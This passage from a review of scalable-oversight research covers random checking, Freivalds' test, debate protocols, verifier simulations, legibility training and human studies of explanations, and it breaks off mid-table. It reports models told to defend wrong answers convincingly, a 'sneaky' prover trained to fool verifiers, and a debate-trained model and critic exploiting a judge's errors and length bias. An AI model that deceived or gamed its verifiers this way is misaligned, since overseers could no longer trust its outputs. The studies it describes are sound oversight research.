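| Guaranteed acceptance of a true claim if *c* = 0.9 | 0.1% | 53% |

Here δ is 0.05, and the last row assumes that the model always answers adequately. A perfect organiser could check all 20 requirements once and be certain. An organiser with a reliability of 0.9 would miss the conflict up to 10% of the time in one pass. Going through the list twice takes 40 checks and reduces the risk to 1%. Random draws do badly partly because they repeat requirements. Without repeats, a perfect organiser would still need to check 19 of the 20 for a 95% chance of finding the conflict.

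An organiser may prefer to follow up whatever looks suspicious in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues allow this if every round has a fixed chance of using a random check instead, but the guarantee is then based only on the random checks. With 100 requirements, a one-in-five chance of a random check each round and a reliability of 0.9, the organiser would need 1,663 passes. If the organiser has time for only 20 rounds, the protocol rejects every schedule, even good ones.

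The other example is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose that *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a model claims that it is *C*, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). To test the claim without working out the product:

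1. Toss a coin for each column to get a list of zeros and ones, such as (1, 1).
2. Multiply *B* by the list, which gives (11, 15).
3. Multiply *A* by that result, which gives (41, 93).
4. Multiply *C* by the original list, which gives (41, 94).
5. Compare the two results. They differ, so the claim is false.

The list (0, 1) would also have exposed the error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) would have missed it. For matrices of any size, at least half of the possible lists expose a given error. If the coin tosses for all the other columns are fixed, changing the toss for a wrong entry's column from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in that entry's row, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two values.

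For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the school method takes a billion multiplications. One Freivalds check takes about three million, so five take 1.5% of the work. Someone who instead recalculated random entries of *C* would have one chance in a million of finding a single wrong entry with each try, so they would need about three million tries of 1,000 multiplications each, three times the work of calculating the whole product.

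Zhang and colleagues also use the test to show that an exact check can be worse than several inexact ones when a person does the checking. In their example, a person who multiplies two 20-by-20 matrices directly gets the right answer 93.8% of the time, so the risk of accepting a false product can be as high as 6.2%. Five Freivalds checks take the same total effort, and each is about 99% reliable. Together they reduce the risk to 3.3% and accept a true product at least 91% of the time. Zhang and colleagues assume these reliabilities rather than measure them. If the mental load were half what they assume, direct multiplication would meet the same targets.

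### Making an error spread

Random checking works for the matrix because one wrong entry affects at least half of all possible checks, whereas a conflict in the schedule affects only one in 20. Walfish and Blumberg similarly point out in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* that auditing a small sample of a computer's results works only if errors are fairly frequent. When errors may be rare, the protocol has to make each one show up in many places.

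The organiser could try to do this for the schedule by choosing requirements with coin tosses and asking whether the number of broken ones among them is odd. If the schedule has any conflict, the correct answer is "odd" for exactly half of the possible selections. But the model can always reply "even", and the organiser would have to check about ten requirements to verify the reply. Freivalds' test avoids this problem because the verifier can combine the columns with little computation before multiplying. In most other tasks the prover has to do the combining, and the verifier needs a way to detect false answers.

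In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991), Babai, Fortnow and colleagues showed that any formal proof can be rewritten so that a verifier can check it by reading a few random places. The prover writes the proof in an error-correcting code, which spreads each piece of information over the whole text. If the text does not encode a valid proof, the verifier will probably notice. The checking time grows with a power of the logarithm of the proof's length, so it increases very slowly as proofs get longer.

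The statement of the theorem needs the same encoding. Otherwise the prover could supply a valid proof of a slightly different theorem, and a few random checks would probably not reveal the difference.

The verifier also has to keep the questions unpredictable, because a prover who knows which places the verifier will read can make just those places look right. Walfish and Blumberg describe three ways to prevent this:

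- The verifier asks questions in rounds, as a lawyer questions a witness, and each answer limits what the prover can consistently say next.
- The prover commits to the whole encoded text by cryptographic means before it sees any questions.
- The verifier encrypts the questions so that the prover can answer them without knowing what they are.

Early versions of these protocols would have taken thousands of years to run. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed a protocol in which the prover's work stays manageable and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. Walfish and Blumberg report later systems in which, for some kinds of computation, the prover does 10 to 100 times as much work as the computation itself requires.

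All of this assumes that the task is an exact computation, but many tasks also depend on human judgment, such as whether each passage of a contract is acceptable. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats such a task as a program that sends questions to a person and takes the answers as correct. It cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof with a single prover can cover all programs of this kind. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier may have to check every answer. One way to avoid this problem is to add a second prover that argues against the first.

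Chen and colleagues keep a single prover and require the program to be *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the answers are wrong. If the result survives any change to 5% of the answers, a prover who wants a different result must falsify more than 5% of them, and 59 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a false answer. The schedule also needed 59 checks, but here they are enough even for a program that asks 20,000 questions or a million. The full protocol also has to prove that the program asked the right questions, which is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers.

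Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement where people's judgments are involved, because people make mistakes. They suggest rewording questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against slips by individual judges, but it can't make a conclusion robust when a single fact decides it. One ruinous clause can spoil a contract, and a schedule that fails one of 20 requirements has a conflict however many people agree about the other 19.

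### Language models in both roles

Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model, the prover, defends an answer and another plays the verifier. They did not test their protocol on people. The simulations use a method from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim, for up to 12 rounds. The researchers then compare the answers the verifier accepted unchanged with all the others.

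They used two sets of questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Humanity's Last Exam covers many more fields and is harder, and the simulations used 513 of its questions. In this table, "accepted" means accepted without a change of answer:

| Questions | Prover / verifier | False answers accepted | True answers accepted | Accuracy: accepted / others |
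|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 | 94% / 51% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 | 98% / 63% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 | 97% / 91% |
| Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 | 15% / 22% |
| Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 | 59% / 31% |

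For the first two pairs, acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was correct, although the verifiers did not accept between a third and nearly half of the correct answers. Nearly all the answers accepted in the Gemini pair were correct, but so were most of those not accepted, so acceptance added little information. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted a larger share of incorrect answers than of correct ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

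Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged what it partly understood and accepted what it could not assess. A verifier can spot a faulty inference without knowing the subject, but it needs that knowledge to spot a false fact. Sedoc and colleagues present the reversal, in which accepted claims were less accurate than rejected ones, as a warning that users can see without knowing the correct answers. But Zhang and colleagues point out that users need the correct answers to calculate the difference in accuracy. Without those answers, users would see only which claims were accepted or rejected.

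Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model and was told to keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could easily be chance. These rates, 6% and 9%, are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, probably because honest mistakes occur mostly on hard questions, while the deception test included easy ones. Soundness has to hold for every strategy a prover might try, and this test covered only two instructions to deceive.

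A simpler method did about as well as the dialogue on GPQA. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each question eight times and kept an answer only if all eight attempts agreed. They kept answers to 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. In one version of the dialogue, Haiku had to challenge at least once before accepting an answer. It accepted 65% of the answers, and 89.9% of those were right. The two methods make partly different mistakes, and answers that passed both were right 96% of the time.

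No verifier in these simulations carried out a check with a known *q*, so the results don't test the theorems. They also don't help estimate *c*, which describes how reliably a person carries out a check.

### Judges who saw one step each

Some evidence about human checkers comes from an experiment that William Saunders and colleagues ran at Ought, a research organisation (2020). It tested *factored evaluation*, in which each judge sees only a small part of an argument. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote claims about them that were clearly true or clearly false. They supported each claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined it. Judges who had not read the review then assessed single steps, such as whether the quotations supported one of the smaller claims.

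The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. In the most detailed version, the arguments had about four steps each, and at least four people judged every step. An argument passed only if all of its steps passed, the same rule that Zhang and colleagues use. With the best settings the researchers found, the method accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones, and was correct on 69% of the arguments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance.

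The researchers chose those settings after seeing the results. With two other reasonable settings, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, and overall accuracy was 59% with one and 55% with the other. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the verdict depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' answers.

Judges accepted true claims at roughly the low rate that the formula for longer reviews predicts. If they pass each sound step 81% of the time and the steps are independent, they would accept an argument with 4.2 steps about 41% of the time (0.81⁴·²). They accepted ten of the 24 true claims, or 42%. This match does not show that the judges' true reliability was 81%, but it shows how moderate error rates for single steps can make a combined verdict poor.

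False claims got through for a different reason. The evidence against them was scattered over the whole review, so a judge who saw one step saw too little of it. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Several remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a member of the group had graduated from college, but no short quotation was enough to correct the impression. In Freivalds' test, by contrast, a single error shows up in at least half of the checks.

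Dividing a review into small checks helps only if a false claim must fail at least one of them. The film arguments didn't guarantee this, because an expert could choose steps that each looked sound. Ought expected larger arguments and rebuttals in the experts' own words to help, but its results do not show whether adding a layer of smaller claims made any difference. The same experts wrote both the claims and the arguments for them, so the results may not apply to claims from other sources.

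### Where would the numbers come from in medicine?

Zhang and colleagues treat *q* and *c* as inputs that each application must supply. For matrices, *q* comes from algebra, and for schedules it comes from a complete list of requirements. Some medical claims have such a list, but it may be too long to help. Suppose a program reports that none of a patient's 5,000 genetic variants explains an illness, but one of them does. A geneticist who picks a variant at random each time would need about 15,000 examinations for a 95% chance of finding it, assuming each examination is conclusive.

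A laboratory test is a more promising source. If a model claims that a patient has an infection, a doctor can order a blood test, and the model has no influence on the result. If the test is positive for 5% of people without the infection, *q* appears to be 0.05, and one positive result raises the evidence value to 20, which is enough for acceptance. But if the laboratory handles only 99% of samples correctly, the value is 16.8 and the doctor needs more evidence.

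But the 5% is an average over patients, and soundness has to hold for each false claim. A patient may have an antibody that makes the test positive every time. For that patient *q* is 1, and repeating the test adds nothing. A deceptive model that had the patients' records could make its false claims about those patients. A second test that works in a different way is better evidence than a repeat, but only to the extent that the two tests fail for different reasons.

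A hospital that mixes in checks with known answers to catch careless approvals can also use them to estimate *c*. If a doctor carries out 95 of 100 such checks correctly, the doctor's reliability is at least about 90%, at the 95% confidence level. This figure is also an average, but Zhang and colleagues require *c* to hold at every point in the conversation, including when the model gives accurate information in a form that makes the check harder. They say an average success rate is not evidence for such a bound.

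For some checks, "correct" has no agreed meaning. Anyone can look up whether a blood result belongs to the right patient, but if two radiologists disagree about a faint opacity, the hospital may have no standard for measuring either one's *c*.

Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment on people that would at least replace the assumed figures with measured ones. Three groups would have the same total time. One would review each claim in a single pass, another would do small checks with all the evidence in front of them, and the third would do the same checks but ask the model for evidence as they went. A hospital could run the experiment on old cases in which later tests had settled the diagnosis, and count how often each group accepted a wrong diagnosis or rejected a right one.

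## Debate between models, and training models to be checkable

A person who picks checks at random will usually miss an error that only one check would reveal. A second model that knows the subject as well as the first could point to it. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which one wins. Because a win for one model is a loss for the other, each is rewarded for exposing the other's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly.

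The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test. In their experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time without debate and 88.9% of the time when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. The agents could not alter the pixels, and Irving and colleagues point out that debate works only if the material the debaters reveal can't be false.

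### Counting primes with a single check

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose one model, Alice, claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round, Alice splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half. The other model, Bob, picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

| Disputed claim | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob disputes |
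|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

The judge confirms that each pair of counts adds up, then checks whether 15 is prime. Alice loses because 15 is 3 × 5. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts have to add up to seven, so the count for at least one half would still be wrong.

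The full tree of claims, from the whole range down to the individual numbers, has 31 entries, and the judge sees nine of them. For the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), the tree has about two billion entries. The judge sees 61 of them and still tests only one number.

A debate in ordinary language can narrow in the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine a debate about a large change to a program. The reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one call to a software library. The coding model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

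### What the theory promises

In a debate with one statement each, Alice can win on question *q* if

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

In words, she has a statement *x* such that the judge *H* sides with her whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternating statements and can settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues proved that, with ideal play, a judge who does only quick calculations can use debate to settle every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Interactive proofs with one prover can settle the same problems, but only the debate theorem still holds when the computation includes questions to a person.

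The original proof assumes that both models have unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest model does little more work than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest protocol, one model writes out its entire argument, the other flags one step as wrong, and the judge checks that step. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

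The judge also has very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that for a computation with *s* elementary steps, the judge needs at most

log₂ *s* + 3 bits

of the debate. For a billion steps that is 33 bits: 30 to read which step Bob disputes, one for Alice's result at that step and two for the values that went into it.

People often disagree about a single step, so the 2023 paper also covers those cases. In its example, one model, Alice, reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one for a flaw in its method. Alice has to predict what share of people would see the flaw, say three quarters. If the opposing model, Bob, objects, the researchers ask human raters, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw.

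The number of raters is constant but not small. It depends on *K*, which limits how strongly the final result can react to small shifts in people's answers. For *K* = 1, the published protocol requires

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million answers

to the one disputed question. Constants in proofs of this kind are usually much larger than practice needs, and a formal version of the proof in Lean uses different ones. Still, "a constant number" means only that the figure does not grow with the argument.

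The theorems also make strong assumptions about the judge and the models. They treat human answers as correct by definition, so a prejudice that most raters share would count as truth. They also assume that the models can predict those answers. Doubly-efficient debate further requires that the models be able to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time.

### A flaw that neither side can find

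Writing out a very long argument in full is impractical. In the prime-counting debate, Alice avoided this by expanding only the disputed part, but that approach has a serious weakness.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both models can use fast tests to learn that the number has factors without finding them. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten equal ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of the ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which. If he guesses, and guesses again as Alice subdivides the range he chose, the chance that the factor is still in the disputed range after six rounds is one in a million, so Alice will almost certainly end up defending a true statement.

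This is an *obfuscated argument*, in which both models know there is a flaw but neither can say where. Here Bob could show the judge the fast test instead, but many subjects have no equivalent test. The judge can't side with whoever says "there must be a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. According to the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem arose naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still listed it as unsolved.

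### Estimating where the mistake is

The 2025 paper's reply is *prover-estimator debate*, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice receives

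*d* × (answer − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's probability, the answer is 1 for true and 0 for false, and *d* is +1 if she called the estimate too low and −1 if she called it too high. Bob loses what she gains.

Suppose one of an argument's ten parts is false and neither model can identify it. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, and it would also be zero if she said "too high". Bob can still reject the whole argument, because he is sure that one of its parts is false. In earlier rounds, where no person judges, the protocol compares Bob's estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its parts imply, so he can't gain by being inconsistent.

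Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't beat by much on average, with an amount of work related to hers. Their guarantee that an honest Alice can win also requires that she know the answer to every part and that her argument be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

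A claim that most studies support a drug can be stable. If two thirds of the studies support it, at least a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. With a 1% chance of error in each study, the conclusion fails at most 4% of the time, however many studies there are. In a ten-step proof where every step has to hold, ρ is 10 and the risk can reach 10%. The possible reward for honesty shrinks as ρ grows, and shrinks further with each level of the argument.

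The protocol may reject a true claim if Alice's only argument for it is unstable, but the guarantee against false claims doesn't depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use the debate for the rest.

This guarantee is weaker than cryptographic soundness because it holds on average over many questions, not for each false claim. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method of constructing one requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds something similar. The upper limit on Bob's work includes a factor of 8 to the power *q*, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. For ten parts, that factor is about a billion. The July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error in how an earlier version defined stability.

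### Doing without the second model

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. People most need oversight when they can't be sure that any model is truthful. The protocols Chen and colleagues propose use a single prover and need few human judgments, provided that the result would still hold if a small share of the answers were wrong.

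A prover could still cheat by adapting its later answers to the questions it has already received. Chen and colleagues require the prover to commit to a summary of its answers at the start, then check one layer of questions at a time. The number of human judgments grows with the number of layers. A cryptographic version avoids this growth but is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

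In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) rely on the prover being a program on the verifier's own machine. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks about one answer, then restores the saved state and asks about another. The prover can't adapt to earlier questions because it has no memory of them. This fails if the prover can store information anywhere that the verifier doesn't also restore.

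They tested the protocol on computations that consult a judge up to 67 million times. The verifier needed a median of about 76 judgments, with about a one-in-a-trillion chance of error. The judge was a digit classifier like the one in the first debate experiment, so the test did not measure human error. The computations also had to be very robust, because 76 random checks reach that error rate only if about 30% of the judge's answers would have to be wrong to change the result.

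### Do debates help judges?

Early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with two opposing human debaters than with a single adviser, who argued for one answer that might be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that many of the judges' errors with a single adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) let judges see all the material, judges still did better with debate than with a single adviser, but they did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone. Part of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text rather than from better reasoning.

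In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging disputed claims about Covid-19 were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and less often after hearing one adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the topic. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The table shows accuracy before and after, with the AI judges tested without any planted belief:

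| Judge | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but it started from a low base. People answered correctly 53 times out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consulting the single adviser. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs without making people reliable judges.

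Carro and colleagues raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by pooling their votes and weighting them by confidence. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. In discussions among identical AI judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the right one. This casts doubt on the claim that lies are harder to defend than the truth, although the pattern reversed when the judges were different models.

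Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. Compared with a single adviser, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its criticism. In the two combinations where it made no difference, judges checked far less themselves once a critic was present and treated its opinion as evidence in itself.

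Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but the condition is easy to test before anyone relies on a debate. A debate without rebuttals may also be enough, because removing them all made no measurable difference and most of the benefit came from one independent critique.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A model can also learn to produce work that is easier to check in the first place. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this quality *legibility*. They trained three kinds of model in repeated rounds:

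- a small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct;
- a "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted;
- a "sneaky" prover earned rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

The verifier learned from new deceptions in each round and became harder to fool. The researchers also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, even though only a small model had acted as the checker during training.

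A model trained to be both correct and easy to check solves fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two jobs. One model solves the problem, and another learns to translate its solution into a form that a verifier can check. Because the solver stays unchanged, accuracy does not fall. The translations looked easier to follow, but the researchers have not yet measured whether people check them better.

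### Does the same training make models more persuasive?

In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training continued. The two provers learned from the same verifier and differed only in which solutions earned a reward. Using an answer key, the training rewarded the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions and the other for correct ones. Without a key, developers can reward only acceptance, so a persuasive mistake earns as much reward as a clear, correct solution.

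In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. They used the answer key only to measure the results. When the model simply had to convince the judge, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge's errors.

The researchers then had the same model also play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training with the answer key. It also stayed near its peak, which is more important because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

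The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining complicated mistakes. They think debate training will usually go wrong in this way unless developers restrict the players.

Khan and colleagues found that, in debates about a hidden text, making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. Skilled advocacy probably helps a true answer more when the text supports it and an opponent can expose misquotation, but a single adviser has no such opponent.

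Developers can tell which effect they are getting by measuring how often people accept correct solutions and how often they accept incorrect ones, before and after training the model. Overall accuracy can hide the difference. Suppose people initially accept 70% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones, and after training accept 95% and 40%. If 80% of the solutions are correct, overall accuracy rises from 72% to 88%, but people are now twice as likely to accept an incorrect solution.

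## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch machine errors

Explanations could help people catch a machine's errors by showing them when its reasons are bad. Researchers test this by measuring *overreliance*, the share of a machine's wrong recommendations that people accept. In most of the dozens of experiments run by 2023, explanations had not helped people and machines make better decisions together. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposed a simple account of why.

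### A maze and a chest X-ray

Fok and Weld claim that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the machine's recommendation. They use a demanding standard of improvement, *complementary performance*, in which the person and the machine together do better than either does alone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who accepts every recommendation is exactly as accurate as the machine, and someone who ignores them all gains nothing. To beat both, a person has to accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones.
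2. The machine's overall record can't tell them which is which, because it is the same for every case.
3. The person therefore has to check the particular recommendation, which saves work only if checking is easier than solving the problem from scratch.
4. Most explanations describe how the machine reached its answer, for example by listing the features that counted most. A machine can have a credible reason for a wrong answer, or a poor reason for a right one.
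5. Explanations of this kind will therefore rarely produce complementary performance.

Suppose a program reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check this. If the program draws the path, the person only has to follow it to see whether it crosses a wall. The path is a certificate that can confirm the claim but not refute it, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

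Suppose a program reports that a patient has pneumonia and highlights a cloudy area on the chest X-ray. The doctor can confirm that the area is cloudy, although fluid from heart failure can look cloudy too. The highlight shows the doctor where to look, but the doctor still has to make the diagnosis.

The same type of explanation can help people check one answer but not another. If a program answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can verify the answer at once. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the reader can't tell from those lines that the review ends in disappointment.

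Verification can make even a bad machine useful. Fok and Weld imagine one that identifies only 10% of images correctly but whose explanations let people tell for certain when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would accept those answers and work out the rest, for an accuracy of

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

The evidence for the theory is a list of 29 earlier experiments. By Fok and Weld's count, the explanations allowed verification in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people did as well when they saw just the machine's answer and confidence. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the experiments' results were already published when they did so.

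One of the researchers' own predictions shows how easy it is to misjudge whether an explanation helps people catch errors. The task is to find which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route. A path to one exit would not settle the question, but the researchers expect that the shortest paths to all three would. Yet a person who sees three paths can only compare those paths. Verifying the answer also requires knowing that no shorter path exists, which is much harder to check.

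People can sometimes catch machine errors without an explanation. Experienced photographers know that automatic exposure fails on snow, so they override it there. A doctor who knows where a model tends to fail could do the same.

### Will people make an easy check?

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the maze case with 340 people. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them real. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

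The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares on each side. It made no clear difference in mazes with sides of 10 or 25 squares, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes. They think people weigh the effort of checking the machine against the effort of trusting it. An explanation saves little effort in a small maze because the maze is already easy to solve.

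Making an explanation verifiable is therefore not enough, because people must also find the effort it saves worthwhile. The experiment also made errors easy to catch. No legal path leads to a false exit, so every wrong explanation had a visible flaw, whereas a wrong diagnosis can come with an explanation in which every statement is true.

### Fluent reasons and invented facts

Written explanations look easier to check than highlights on an X-ray. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested them on 80 people recruited online, split into five groups that saw different kinds of help. Each person judged 20 claims from a set that other people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool readers. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, now several generations old, and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

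| What people saw | Their accuracy when the explanation was right | Their accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The model's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The rows without a single explanation show how people did on the same two sets of claims with other help.

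People took about one minute to judge each claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages, and their overall accuracy was nearly the same (74% and 73%). But people with an explanation were less accurate than the model alone, and when the model was wrong, they were less accurate than random guessing.

At the rates in the table, people score higher with explanations than with passages whenever the model is right more than about 70% of the time. If the model is right 95% of the time, people would score about 84% with explanations and 78% with passages, but with explanations they would catch only about a third of its mistakes. A more accurate model can therefore make explanations look more useful on average without making anyone better at catching errors.

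Showing readers arguments on both sides, a very short form of debate, raised their accuracy by 21 points on claims the model had misjudged but lowered it by 14 points on claims it had judged correctly. Because the model was usually right, accuracy fell overall. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third for wins among baseball managers, when he ranked fifth. Both arguments cited Wikipedia, one for third place and the other for fifth, and readers had no way to tell which citation was invented. The experiment didn't meet a condition that Irving and colleagues had set for debate, that the material the debaters reveal can't be false.

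Adding the passages to the explanation gave no significant improvement over either one alone, though it should have solved this problem. When the explanation was wrong, people who had both and still judged correctly had mostly relied on the passages. Those who judged correctly with only the explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. Checking for contradictions takes little effort and no knowledge of the subject, but newer models probably contradict themselves less often.

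### When the explanation displays the fault

Fok and Weld acknowledge that describing a machine's reasoning can sometimes expose an error. For example, a doctor should become suspicious if a program diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested a similar situation with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

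The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some of the predictions they saw came from an ordinary model and others from systematically biased models. Half of the clinicians also saw images marking what had influenced the predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these images showed the biased models relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

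Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with image explanation |
|---|---|---|
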